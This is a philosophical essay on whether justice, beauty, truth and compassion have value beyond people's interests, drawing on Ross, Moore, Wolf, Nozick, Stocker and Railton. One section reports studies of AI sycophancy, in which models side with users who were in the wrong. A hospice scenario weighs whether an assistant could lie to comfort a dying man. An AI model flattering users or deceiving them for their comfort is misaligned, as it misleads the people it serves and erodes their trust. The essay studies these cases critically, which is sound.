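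We can't tell from the arithmetic which reading is correct. One way to decide is to use Darwall's idea that a person's good is what someone who cares about him wants for his sake. The landlord's mother may admit that he doesn't deserve his dinner, but it would be odd for her to think that he benefits less from it than a better man would. That favours the second reading, on which justice is a value in addition to people's interests.

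Neither reading covers everything people mean by desert. If the vicious person in the unjust world loses 8 units of pleasure and nobody gains anything, the total falls from 11 to 3. Someone who thinks cruel people ought to be unhappy would call the change an improvement. Hurka mentions a stricter view, on which pleasure is good only if a morally virtuous person has it. The formula would then be p × v, and the worlds would score 9 and 1. But even on this view, the vicious person's pleasure is only worthless, not bad.

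### Levelling down

Ross has little to say about equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people would give scarce intensive-care beds to the worst-off patients first, for reasons unrelated to virtue, even if this didn't produce the best outcome overall.

Some egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Suppose two sisters have well-being levels of 5 and 2, and an illness brings the luckier sister down to 2. These egalitarians can say that the illness makes things worse overall, because the loss of 3 units matters more than the gain in equality. But they have to say that it makes things better in one respect, because the sisters are now equal. The levelling-down objection is that it doesn't make things better in any respect, since neither sister is better off.

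Larry Temkin, an American philosopher who defends equality, calls the principle behind this objection "the Slogan" in his book *Inequality* (1993). The principle is that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. Anyone who accepts it has accepted much of welfarism. Temkin tries to show what else we would have to give up if we accepted it.

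One of Temkin's arguments uses Parfit's cases about future people. If the present generation uses up the world's resources, it will change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will exist in two hundred years. Their lives may be much worse than the lives that other people would have had. None of them would have been better off under a different policy, because they wouldn't have existed. Yet this outcome seems worse than one in which other people live better lives. Temkin also appeals to the kind of justice that interested Ross. If the worst murderers turned out to be happier than the saints in an afterlife, many people would think there was something bad about this, even if making the murderers less happy would do nobody any good.

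These are strong arguments against using the Slogan as a premise, but they don't show that the luckier sister's illness is good in any respect. Someone can accept that the happy murderers are a bad thing and still think that levelling down is in no way an improvement.

*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* gives an argument that doesn't depend on the Slogan. Two saints, Sebastian and Thomas, each deserve 20 units of well-being, but Sebastian has 8 and Thomas has 4. Some philosophers think that desert is partly comparative, so that people who deserve the same should fare equally well. If so, one thing gets better when Sebastian drops to 4, as Hurka accepts. The paper tests this with a case in which the saints live on separate uninhabited islands and Sebastian drops to 4 because he loses part of his hand to an infection. It then compares this with a case in which Thomas never existed. If equality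 with Thomas had any value, Sebastian's injury should be worse in the second case, where no gain in equality offsets it, but it doesn't seem to be.

The island example may make this too easy, however, because the saints will never meet. Part of what people dislike about inequality is how it affects those who live together, for instance when some can look down on others. Someone who thinks justice reduces to interests could explain that by saying that people have an interest in being respected.

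Prioritarianism keeps much of the appeal of equality and avoids levelling down. Parfit set it out in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They don't think the gap between people matters in itself. With square roots as the weighting again, the sisters' levels of 5 and 2 score 2.24 + 1.41 = 3.65. After the illness, the score falls to 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83, and prioritarians have no reason to see anything good in the change. If the luckier sister could instead share what she has, so that both were at 3.5, the score would rise from 3.65 to 3.74.

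A prioritarian can be a welfarist and still have a principle for distributing benefits, because she needs to know only how well off each person is. But she has to decide how much priority to give to the worse off, and she can't work that out from an account of what is good for each person.

Her view is also difficult to combine with the formula that favoured Ross's just world. On that formula, people in the just world have 18 and 1 units of well-being, and people in the unjust world have 2 and 9. If we add the square roots of these numbers, the just world still scores higher, by 5.24 to 4.41. If we use logarithms, which give more priority to the worse off, the two worlds tie, because 18 × 1 equals 2 × 9. If we care only about the worst-off person, the unjust world is better, because its worst-off person has 2 units rather than 1.

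The formula lowers the vicious person's well-being to reflect his bad character, so the prioritarian sees him as a badly-off person who needs help. She could avoid this by treating people who are badly off because of their own cruelty differently from those who just had bad luck, but she would then be relying on more than their levels of well-being.

### How people are treated

Hurka describes a pattern of punishment that looks unfair even though nobody is punished more than they deserve. A state executes every Black murderer who deserves the death penalty, but only some of the white murderers who do. He thinks the pattern is bad in itself, apart from the fact that some guilty people escape. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* agrees that something else is wrong, but explains it differently. Suppose jurors judge bad acts by good-looking people more harshly, so that good-looking murderers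 are more likely to be executed, and nobody has noticed. The paper finds this a weaker reason than the racial disparity for abolishing the death penalty, and concludes that the racism, and the harm it does when others notice, are what make the first case bad. That seems slightly hasty, since a man who discovered that he was going to be executed because of his looks would have a serious complaint, though his complaint would also be about how the jury reached its decision.

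We can also remove the guilt from the example. A city has one flat to let and two families who need it equally. Whoever gets it will be at 8 units of well-being, and the other family will be at 3. The city could toss a coin or use software that has learned to prefer one ethnic group. Suppose the same family would win either way, and the losers will never know how the city chose. Well-being is then the same in both cases, so a welfarist who counts only the usual interests has no reason to prefer the coin in this instance. She can rightly say that biased software does great harm when cities use it thousands of times. But the city still wrongs the losing family if it uses the software just this once. To say so, she has to add fair treatment to the list of interests, which raises the same difficulties as the scapegoat case.

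In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) uses Rawls's theory to consider what justice requires of real AI systems. The theory applies to the "basic structure" of society, meaning the main institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Gabriel argues that AI is now part of this structure because courts use it in bail and parole decisions, governments use it to decide who gets welfare support, and lenders use it to decide who gets a mortgage. Such systems can also affect what they predict. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's observation that if a credit-scoring system labels someone a risk and the lender charges her more, she becomes more likely to default.

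One of Rawls's requirements, the difference principle, is fairly close to an account based on interests. It allows inequalities in goods such as income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. Gabriel points out that this standard is demanding. Suppose the worst-off borrowers have 30 units of these goods under the present lending system, and would have 32 under one new design and 36 under another. The first design improves on the present system but doesn't meet the standard, because the second would do more for them. The principle differs from prioritarianism in measuring Rawls's primary goods instead of well-being, but a defender of interests could easily adopt something like it.

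His other requirements are less about results. Equal basic liberties include the rule of law, which Gabriel takes to forbid public institutions from applying their rules unevenly, whether the bias comes from an official or from software. People should also have fair equality of opportunity, so that those with similar abilities have roughly similar prospects whatever their race, sex or class. Gabriel notes that these two requirements may conflict, since applying the same rule to everyone may produce very different results for different groups.

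He also defends Rawls's condition of publicity, which says that citizens should be able to know and accept the grounds on which major institutions work. This counts against secret hiring and lending algorithms. It also means that a company can't justify using AI in a public role just by citing its own goals, and that developers should test their systems and explain them in plain language. Explanations are useful to people, because they help to correct mistakes. But on Gabriel's view citizens are entitled to them anyway, and a woman whose loan application was rightly refused can still ask why. (He and Geoff Keeling later built an account of alignment around the fair treatment of people's claims.)

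Someone who thinks justice can be reduced to people's interests can reply that rights exist to protect those interests. Rawls says that the basic liberties protect "fundamental interests that have special significance". Gabriel suggests that privacy may now belong among them, and cites the legal scholar Andrei Marmor's view that a right to privacy is closely connected with well-being. Raz holds that a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for others to have a duty. If they are correct, a society of beings with no interests would have no use for rights.

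This is a good account of why people have rights, but it doesn't make a right just another interest to add up. Ronald Dworkin treats rights as trumps that defeat appeals to the general good, and Robert Nozick treats them as side-constraints that limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Suppose the police in a neighbouring city will frame two innocent men unless the police here frame one. An adviser that counted each framing as a harm and tried to minimise the total would recommend framing the one man. But if he has a right not to be framed by the police here, they violate it even if they frame him to reduce the number of framings.

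Ross agrees that it is wrong to harm one person to prevent harm to two others. Some philosophers find this paradoxical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because if harming people is so bad, it seems we should want as little of it as possible. David Phillips, who is otherwise sympathetic to Ross, would give up the separate duty not to harm for this reason. He tries to explain why harming is especially bad by pointing to the harmer's attitude, since it is vicious to want someone to be hurt. But this doesn't explain why it is wrong to harm one person to prevent harm to two others. The police might also frame the man with great regret, without wanting him to be hurt.

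Promises raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good, and breaking it to help James would produce 101. He thinks we should keep the promise unless the difference is much greater. In another of his cases, a dying man hands over his property in return for a promise to pass it on to someone who knows nothing about it. A third person could make better use of the property, and nobody would find out if the promise were broken. Ross calls breaking it "outrageous", but he has trouble explaining why, because he says elsewhere that we think of keeping a promise as bringing some satisfaction to the person we made it to, who in this case is dead.

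Ross thinks a very considerable gain for the community can outweigh people's rights, including their claim not to be used as means to other people's pleasure. On his view, the police should not frame a man to prevent three deaths in a riot if that gain is not large enough, but they might have to if the riot would destroy the city. He gives no rule for deciding when a gain is large enough, and says our judgement in particular cases is highly fallible but is the only guide we have. Rawls complained that a theory of justice that doesn't say how to weigh its principles is only "half a conception". His own theory ranks them, with basic rights ahead of the distribution of wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests replying on Ross's behalf that a trivial violation of someone's rights might be justified if it enormously benefited the people who are worst off.

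## Whether beauty and truth matter apart from their benefit to people

Beauty and truth are better candidates than justice for goods that an account of interests leaves out altogether, because justice concerns how people fare or how others treat them. Examples include the beauty of an empty valley and the accuracy of a record that nobody will read.

### Two worlds that nobody will see

Long before Raz proposed his humanistic principle, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended a similar view in *The Methods of Ethics*. He held that beauty and knowledge are worth pursuing only so far as they contribute to people's happiness or to the excellence of human lives. He knew that artists and scientists don't usually think this way. A sculptor may work for years without considering who will look at the statue, and a scientist may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it.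 But Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to make nature beautiful "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He said that when people call beauty objective, they mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist without minds.

G. E. Moore quoted this passage in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replied that he did consider it rational. He asked his readers to imagine a world containing whatever they most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, a single heap of filth. Nobody ever has lived or could live in either. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to bring it about if we could do nothing more useful. He granted that it would be better still with people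 there to enjoy it. But if the beautiful world is better than the heap of filth even without people, its beauty also adds something to the total value when people are there.

The word "filth" may partly explain why readers judge Moore's ugly world to be worse, because filth stinks and spreads disease. A fairer comparison would set the mountains against the same rock spread out as a grey plain, and it is less obvious that the plain would be worse if nobody could ever see it. Readers also have to picture the two worlds to compare them, so a welfarist can say that they have in effect added a spectator. Moore could fairly answer that we have to picture any case to judge it, and that how we learn about a value is different from what the value consists in.

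Moore gave unseen beauty very little weight. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, he wrote that by far the most valuable things we know of are states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He also said that in practice the pursuit of beauty for its own sake must wait whenever a greater good is equally within reach. If the city's adviser had one spare generator, Moore would have sent it to the hospital ward, even if the ceiling blistered as a result.

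By 1912 Moore had given up even this much. In *Ethics*, which he later said he preferred to *Principia*, he wrote that nothing seems to be intrinsically good unless it contains some consciousness, including some feeling. He had been the most famous defender of the intuition about the two worlds, so his change of mind suggests that the intuition is fragile, though it isn't an argument against it. Moore still wasn't a welfarist, because the claim that every good involves somebody's consciousness is weaker than the claim that every good benefits somebody. A person's grief for a friend, for example, might be good in itself without being good for the person who feels it.

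### The last man and the crystal cavern

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined a man who, after a catastrophe has killed everyone else, spends his remaining days destroying every animal and plant he can reach. Routley thought the man acts wrongly even though he harms no other person, and concluded that an ethics confined to human interests is too narrow.

A welfarist can explain much of this by the harm to the animals, which lose the rest of their lives even if the man kills them painlessly. But many people think it would still be wrong for him to chop down the last oak if only plants were left. They may be judging the man's character, since felling a healthy tree for no reason seems spiteful. Suppose instead that he leaves the oak alone and lightning destroys it an hour after his death. If that is also bad, the reason can't be anyone's character. The intuition seems much weaker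 here, although a conservationist who wants to save the rare plant on the uninhabited island may still have it.

An AI system could face a similar choice without any catastrophe. Suppose a tunnelling machine can take either of two equally cheap and safe routes. One runs through a cavern of giant crystals, where nothing lives and which is too deep and hot for anyone ever to enter. If the designers made the machine consider only interests, it has no reason to prefer either route. On Moore's 1903 view, it should go round the crystals. Going round costs nothing extra, so even designers who think this view is probably wrong have a reason to choose that route. They would have much less reason if it cost an extra million pounds that could pay for a clinic.

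### Good novels and good readers

Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-nothings*, argues that welfarism misdescribes the value even of art that people can see. Her example is the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Gerrit Dou. There is more great art than anyone has time to look at, so if Dou had become a chemist, gallery visitors would have looked at other Dutch paintings and got just as much from them. Perhaps nobody would have been worse off, but Wolf thinks it would still have been a great shame.

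Wolf admits that Dou's paintings do people good in an ordinary sense, as a dermatologist does by treating eczema. But if an equally skilled doctor would otherwise have taken the job, the dermatologist's choice to take it leaves the patients no better off. A stronger kind of benefit, which Wolf calls "robust", is one that people would otherwise have gone without. Many excellent paintings and novels may not provide a robust benefit, but we still admire them.

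Wolf's more important argument is that a novel's goodness must be something other than its benefit to readers, because the goodness explains the benefit. People seem to enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, or at least they read it more avidly and recommend it more often. Suppose that reading *Middlemarch* is nevertheless better for us. To explain why, we mention its complex structure, subtle characters and insight into society, which are what make it a better novel. So *Middlemarch* benefits us because it is good. If being a good novel simply meant benefiting readers, this would amount to saying that it benefits readers because it benefits readers.

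Wolf finds Moore's view obscure and implausible. She thinks art has no value unless somebody could appreciate it. A great painting would not be worth saving if it were in a vault that would destroy it when anyone opened the door, and if humanity had died out, losing the Louvre as well would not be a further loss to regret. On her view, the library's painted ceiling has value as long as people could still see it, even if they would be just as happy looking at something else, but it has none once nobody can ever see it again. She is less sure about mountains and wild species, because nobody made them for an audience, but she thinks philosophers dismiss their value too quickly.

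In *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, Bramble replies on behalf of welfarists that almost every great work has some admirers who would have got less from anything else. If the harpist Joanna Newsom had never picked up a harp, he says, he would have heard some other musician on the radio that day and probably wouldn't have cared much for them. He adds that a work can be good for someone without leaving her better off overall. *Barchester Towers* gives its readers pleasure and insight of a kind they can't get from *Middlemarch*, even if an evening with either does them the same amount of good. This reply deals fairly well with the case of Dou.

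Bramble argues that great novels are more pleasurable for people who understand them. He thinks we overlook this because we confuse how pleasurable an experience is with how gripping it is. A thriller may give a reader goosebumps, while deep absorption in a great novel is hard to notice at the time. He quotes a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never thought about his sense of smell until he lost it, and then found that life had lost much of its savour. This is a good example, but it makes the theory hard to check. If the extra pleasure of *Middlemarch* is so hard to notice, a sceptic may suspect that Bramble has inferred the pleasure from the novel's quality, which is the order of explanation that Wolf recommends.

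A welfarist might do better to accept that a novel benefits readers because it is good, but deny that its goodness is a separate value. Bread nourishes people because of its starch and protein, but we don't conclude that bread has a goodness apart from feeding anyone. The insight in *Middlemarch* may be what benefits its readers, and "a better novel" may just be a short way of referring to features like that. Wolf would ask how we know which features to mention, if not by judging them as literature. The welfarist can answer that we look for the ones that do something for readers. This answer works well for insight, which is useful to have, but less well for a fugue, where it can be hard to say what the listener has gained except that she has heard something beautiful.

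Suppose an AI system must choose which 1,000 of a sound archive's 5,000 decaying tapes to copy. If it estimates only how much future listeners will gain, a superb recording by a forgotten string quartet may score close to zero, because listeners have hundreds of others just as good. Bramble would want the system to allow for the few people who might love this one as they love no other. Wolf would also count the quality of the playing, as long as somebody could hear it. The disagreement will matter more if AI systems learn to produce endless new music that people enjoy just as much, because hardly any old recording will then be robustly good for anyone.

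### The experience machine

On Bramble's account, a novel's value depends on what it is like to read it, and in principle someone could have the same experience without the novel. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could supply such experiences for a whole life. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain while you floated in a tank, so that you seemed to be making a friend or writing a great book, and you wouldn't remember plugging in. If hedonism is true, you should plug in, because the machine offers more pleasure than an ordinary life. Nozick expected people to refuse, and for decades most philosophers treated that refusal as a refutation of hedonism.

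The argument needs a step from what people prefer to what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this step as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in contact with reality, and the best explanation is that such contact is good for them. The inference is only as strong as the evidence that people refuse the machine because they care about reality. They might refuse because they expect the machine to break down or because they don't want to abandon their children, though Nozick told them to ignore such concerns. Or they might prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

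Felipe De Brigard tested this last possibility in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked philosophy students to imagine learning that they were already living in a machine, and whether they would want to leave. He told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

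In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias altogether. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. The students had to say which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on everyone else.

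Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that this comparison is unequal because the machine offers Boris a much more enjoyable life. Someone could think that living in reality is good for Boris but that this much extra pleasure is better. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and presented it to 81 people he recruited online.

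| Scenario | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original, as Weijers tested it | 79 | 84% |
| Already in the machine, no information about real life (De Brigard) | not given here | 54% |
| Already in the machine, real life is in prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 13% |
| Already in the machine, real life is in Monaco (De Brigard) | not given here | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine (Weijers) | 77 | 45% |
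| Boris, with equal pleasure (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |

De Brigard's results, reported in The Chronicle of Higher Education, suggest that people are biased towards the life they know. If reality mattered to them as much as Nozick thought, more than half should have been willing to leave the machine for a life of luxury. But the 13 per cent who would leave for a life in prison are poor evidence of bias, since most people would rather not go to prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives that figure without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look clearer than it was. Leaving the machine may also have meant losing everyone they knew, and Weijers accepts that this could have exaggerated the effect.

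An earlier version of the Boris experiment gives a better idea of the size of the bias. When Boris had already spent half his life in the machine, 60 per cent of 124 students recommended it, compared with 48 per cent of 93 who read a version without the even split. This difference of 12 percentage points is much smaller than the gap of about 39 points between Nozick's original scenario and the final Boris story, so much of that gap probably comes from other changes, such as asking about a stranger instead of oneself.

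Rowland's participants appeared to strongly favor reality, but they couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Of the 73 who chose reality, only one said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself.

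A deeper problem is that choosing reality has no disadvantage in his version. Imagine someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure is good for Boris, but who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that living in reality is worth another 10 units to him. She should choose reality despite being almost a hedonist, because it has an expected advantage of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units and no disadvantage. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses this kind of difficulty, which also applies to Moore's two worlds. If nobody can live in either, choosing the beautiful one has no disadvantage, so a reader who doubts that unseen beauty has any value will still choose it just in case.

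*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another explanation for the refusals. Together, these studies make it unsafe to treat the original refusals as a refutation of hedonism. They leave open the view that contact with reality is one of several goods and that enough pleasure can outweigh it. That view fits the whole table fairly well.

Even if everyone chose reality over the experience machine, this wouldn't show that truth matters apart from its benefit to people. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris. A defender of an interest-based account can agree that reality is good for him and add it to her list of things that benefit people. The experience machine is therefore a much stronger objection to hedonism than to interest-based accounts in general.

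We need a case more like Moore's worlds to find a truth that benefits nobody. Suppose an AI system is copying parish registers and finds that a clerk in 1790 recorded the wrong surname for a drowned sailor. The sailor has no descendants, and no one will ever read the page. Many people would want the system to record the right name if it could do so without giving anything up. Some would say that the sailor is owed this, which would make him a beneficiary of sorts, and others that an accurate record is simply better than an inaccurate one. But because the correction requires no sacrifice, this case is no more decisive than that of the crystals.

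### AI that agrees too readily

Users tend to like agreement, so an assistant trained on their ratings may learn to flatter them or side with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models for this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases.

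In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI became surer that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality and trusted it more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday tasks. Users gave the most sycophantic version of an AI a mean respect rating of 4.47, compared with 3.66 for a version with an objective manner.

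Both studies measured reactions soon after a conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked to an AI every other day about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits, and the fourth had no AI. The first group's AI was sycophantic and actively supported the user's views, the second group's stayed neutral and offered several perspectives, and the third group's challenged the user.

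Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group said their AI understood them better and was more helpful. They also felt better after the conversations and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues attributed part of this to how people compared the AI with other people. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13.

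The effect on satisfaction is small and self-reported. The study found a change in how people felt about their friends, but no significant drop in the time they spent with others. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do about a conflict, without checking whether they did it. So there is fairly good evidence that sycophancy affects attitudes and intentions, but little evidence so far about later conduct.

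In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI. A system that served their preferences would give them what they chose, while one that served their interests would also consider their friendships and unresolved arguments, and would probably disagree with them more often. Defenders of interests can therefore use the evidence on sycophancy to object to flattery without saying that truth has any value of its own, but only because the flattery harms people.

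### A pear tree

A ninety-year-old man in a hospice has about two days to live. He asks his AI assistant whether the pear tree he planted behind his first house is still standing. The assistant finds a recent photograph of the street that shows a garage where the tree used to be. If it tells him that the tree is doing well, he will be happy. He won't find out the truth, nobody else will hear the answer, and he has no decisions left that depend on it.

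A hedonist who looks only at this conversation should want the assistant to lie. But she can point out that the assistant has many users and that its developers are choosing a policy. Suppose it has a million users and could tell a thousand harmless lies a year, each adding 5 units of comfort, for a total of 5,000. If every user loses 0.01 units because they trust it a little less, the total loss is 10,000 units and honesty is the better policy. She can add that models which side with the user in half the cases where a crowd finds him at fault are unlikely to tell only harmless lies. These are good reasons, and they may be enough for a company deciding how to train an assistant today. But they depend on people finding out or on the assistant making mistakes. If the policy is secret and the assistant very reliable, the hedonist should again favor lying, much as the adviser that controlled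 every camera could frame an innocent man.

An objective list theorist can say that the lie is bad for the man himself. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than it would have if the love and respect had been real, though it felt the same. The assistant's lie deprives the dying man of something similar, though much smaller. How much he loses depends on what is on the list. Rice includes meaningful knowledge, and the tree clearly means something to the man, but Fletcher's six goods don't include knowledge. Even if knowledge is on the list, the designers have to weigh it against happiness. If knowing about the garage is worth 3 units to the man and two happy days are worth 5, the assistant should still lie.

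Finnis can avoid this result, because his rule against attacking a basic good covers knowledge as well as life. On his view, the assistant mustn't lie, however much comfort the lie would bring. An interest-based account can therefore explain why the assistant should be honest, but only if it includes a rule against trading some goods for others.

A values-based account can start from what the assistant owes the man, who asked a sincere question and is entitled to an answer that doesn't deceive him. This has less to do with the value of truth than it first appears. If true beliefs were simply good things to produce, the assistant should tell him about the garage, and any number of other facts, even if he never asked. A duty not to deceive him lets it keep quiet about the garage and talk about something else. It may also be able to gently ask whether he wants to hear what it found, although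 by then he will probably have guessed. A values-based account that includes compassion also has a competing reason, and it isn't obvious which should take priority.

Suppose a month earlier, when he was stronger, the man had told the assistant, "If I ask about the old places near the end, just tell me they're all fine." If the assistant owes him honesty, he can release it from that obligation, as he could release a friend from a promise. If the only objection to the lie is that knowledge is good for him, his instruction doesn't make the knowledge any less good, though a list of goods that includes autonomy gives some reason to follow it. A hedonist would have the assistant say the tree is fine with or without the instruction. Most people would probably think the instruction matters a great deal.

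## Whether compassion survives being valued for its benefits

Compassion gave the assistant in the hospice a reason to say that the pear tree was still standing. It looks like the easiest of the four values for an account of interests to include, because it requires someone whose life is going badly, whereas a valley can be beautiful with nobody in it.

The difficulty is about motives. Colin reads in a newspaper that people who help their neighbours have lower blood pressure, so every Thursday he takes soup to Ruth, a widow across the road. Ruth looks forward to his visits. Colin would have gone swimming instead if the newspaper had recommended that for his blood pressure. He is doing Ruth good, but most people wouldn't call him compassionate.

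### Caring about a person

Darwall connects compassion to interests through the meaning of "good for". On his "rational care" theory, something is good for Ruth if a person who cares about her should want it for her sake.

Wanting Ruth's good for her sake involves more than wanting it for its own sake. Mill thought that people who first want money for what it buys can come, by association, to want money itself. Someone could come to want Ruth's good in the same way, as a collector wants a complete set of stamps. He would be disappointed if she fell ill, whereas a person who cared about her would be sad on her behalf. An AI system that only maximised a score for users' well-being would, at best, resemble the collector.

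One objection to Darwall's theory is that caring about someone means responding to what is good for her, so her good has to be settled first. Darwall replies with the example of a novelist who happily believes that her book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two of her friends could agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for her. Darwall thinks they would then be disagreeing only about whether to want it for her sake. He also denies that his theory is circular. He argues that we can recognise caring without defining it, because we explain why someone wants another person's good by saying that he cares about her, and never the other way round.

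The example of the novelist doesn't quite prove Darwall's point. A hedonist could say that the friends disagree about whether anything besides pleasure is good for her, and that what they should want for her follows from the answer. But if Darwall is even roughly right, nobody could work out what is in a person's interest without some grasp of what it is to care about that person. Compassion would then be more than one benefit among others, because we would decide what counts as a benefit from the point of view of someone who cares.

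Compassion would still be a poor guide on its own. Darwall contrasts care with respect, which means letting another person's dignity govern how one acts. A toddler's refusal to eat broccoli may matter only as a sign that eating it would upset him. Once he has grown up, his wishes matter in themselves, and a parent who still considered only his good would be paternalistic. An assistant guided only by compassion might make the same mistake with the translator who works until four in the morning.

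### The visitor who came out of duty

The philosopher Michael Stocker gave the best-known example of a kind act done from the wrong motive. You are in hospital, bored and recovering from a long illness, when Smith visits you again. You thank him for crossing the city to cheer you up, and he says he is only doing his duty. At first you take this for modesty, but as you talk you realise he means it literally. He would have come for anyone he owed a visit, and the visit now seems to have lost much of what made it welcome.

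Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, used such cases to argue that people cannot achieve what modern theories call valuable if that value is what motivates them. His argument about egoists applies to Colin. Love and friendship are among the greatest sources of pleasure, so a person who wants pleasure has good reason to want them. But if he does everything ultimately for his own pleasure, he isn't acting for his friend's sake, and anything else with the same effects could replace his friend. Stocker doesn't think a nobler goal solves the problem. A man who pursues love in general, and values his wife as an instance of it, still doesn't value her for herself.

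The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point with the example of a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reflects that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". According to *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, critics now use the phrase against the theory because a single desire for the greater good seems to displace direct concern for particular people.

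Colin's soup is just as nourishing whatever his motive for bringing it. Stocker accepts that people can do some morally important things well from any motive, such as feeding the sick. But motives are part of what people value in a friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* defines friendship partly by each friend's concern for the other's welfare, for the other's sake. By that definition, Colin could bring Ruth soup for ten years without becoming her friend if he lacked that concern.

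### Love with a wider aim behind it

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks a person can act from love and also have a wider aim, as long as the aim stays in the background most of the time. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) begins with John, who explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, by saying that people should help others when they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Railton agrees that this could reasonably hurt Anne, because she might have hoped that "It's Anne" would be a reason by itself.

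Railton then describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to think less about the score and more about the game. He learns to love the game for its own sake, and he plays better. He hasn't deceived himself, because he still wants to win and would have dropped the new approach if it had made him worse. Railton says that such a person meets a counterfactual condition. The person isn't thinking of the wider aim when he acts, but he would change how he lives if it conflicted with that aim.

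Colin could change in the same way. Suppose he notices that the helpers who seem to thrive are those who get absorbed in other people. He stops checking his watch and starts asking Ruth about her years as a midwife. By spring he lies awake when she has a cough. He remembers why he first came, and he might stop if the visits were ruining his health, but his original reason no longer explains why he visits her.

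Railton argues that concern can be real even if it has conditions attached, because "strength is not the same as structure". A man can be committed to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, even though at most one of these commitments can take priority when they conflict.

Railton's example of a better husband than John is Juan, who says that he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan says that the world is better if people can have marriages like his, and that those who try to save it single-handedly burn out. One week Linda is low, and Juan pays for an extra trip to see her. The fare could have helped dig a well in a village suffering from drought, and we can suppose that this would have done more good. Railton, who judges acts by their consequences, says that Juan acts wrongly. But he adds that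 Juan may have the character he ought to have, because a less devoted Juan might become cynical and do less good over his life.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this doesn't help, because the kind of relationship two people have depends partly on the conditions under which one of them would end it, not only on their motives. If Ruth learned that Colin would stop coming if his blood pressure rose by two points, she would be right to think less of their friendship, even if he sincerely worried about her cough.

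They are right that conditions matter, but some conditions are much worse than others. Most people would be happy to have a friend who would leave them for becoming cruel. Railton notes that it probably matters what a commitment depends on, and he leaves open whether a commitment that depends on a person's own happiness could belong to the happiest kind of life. His reply therefore works well for Juan, whose wider aim includes Linda's good along with everyone else's, but less well for Colin, whose wider aim is his own health.

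### From a person's motives to a system's design

Suppose a company is building an AI companion for widowed people. It could have the system estimate, before each message, which reply would most improve the user's well-being, which would make the system a machine version of John. Alternatively, the company could train the system to attend to the person it is talking to, and the company itself could check every few months whether this helps users. The direct concern, or whatever corresponds to it, would then be part of the system's habits, while the company would hold the wider aim.

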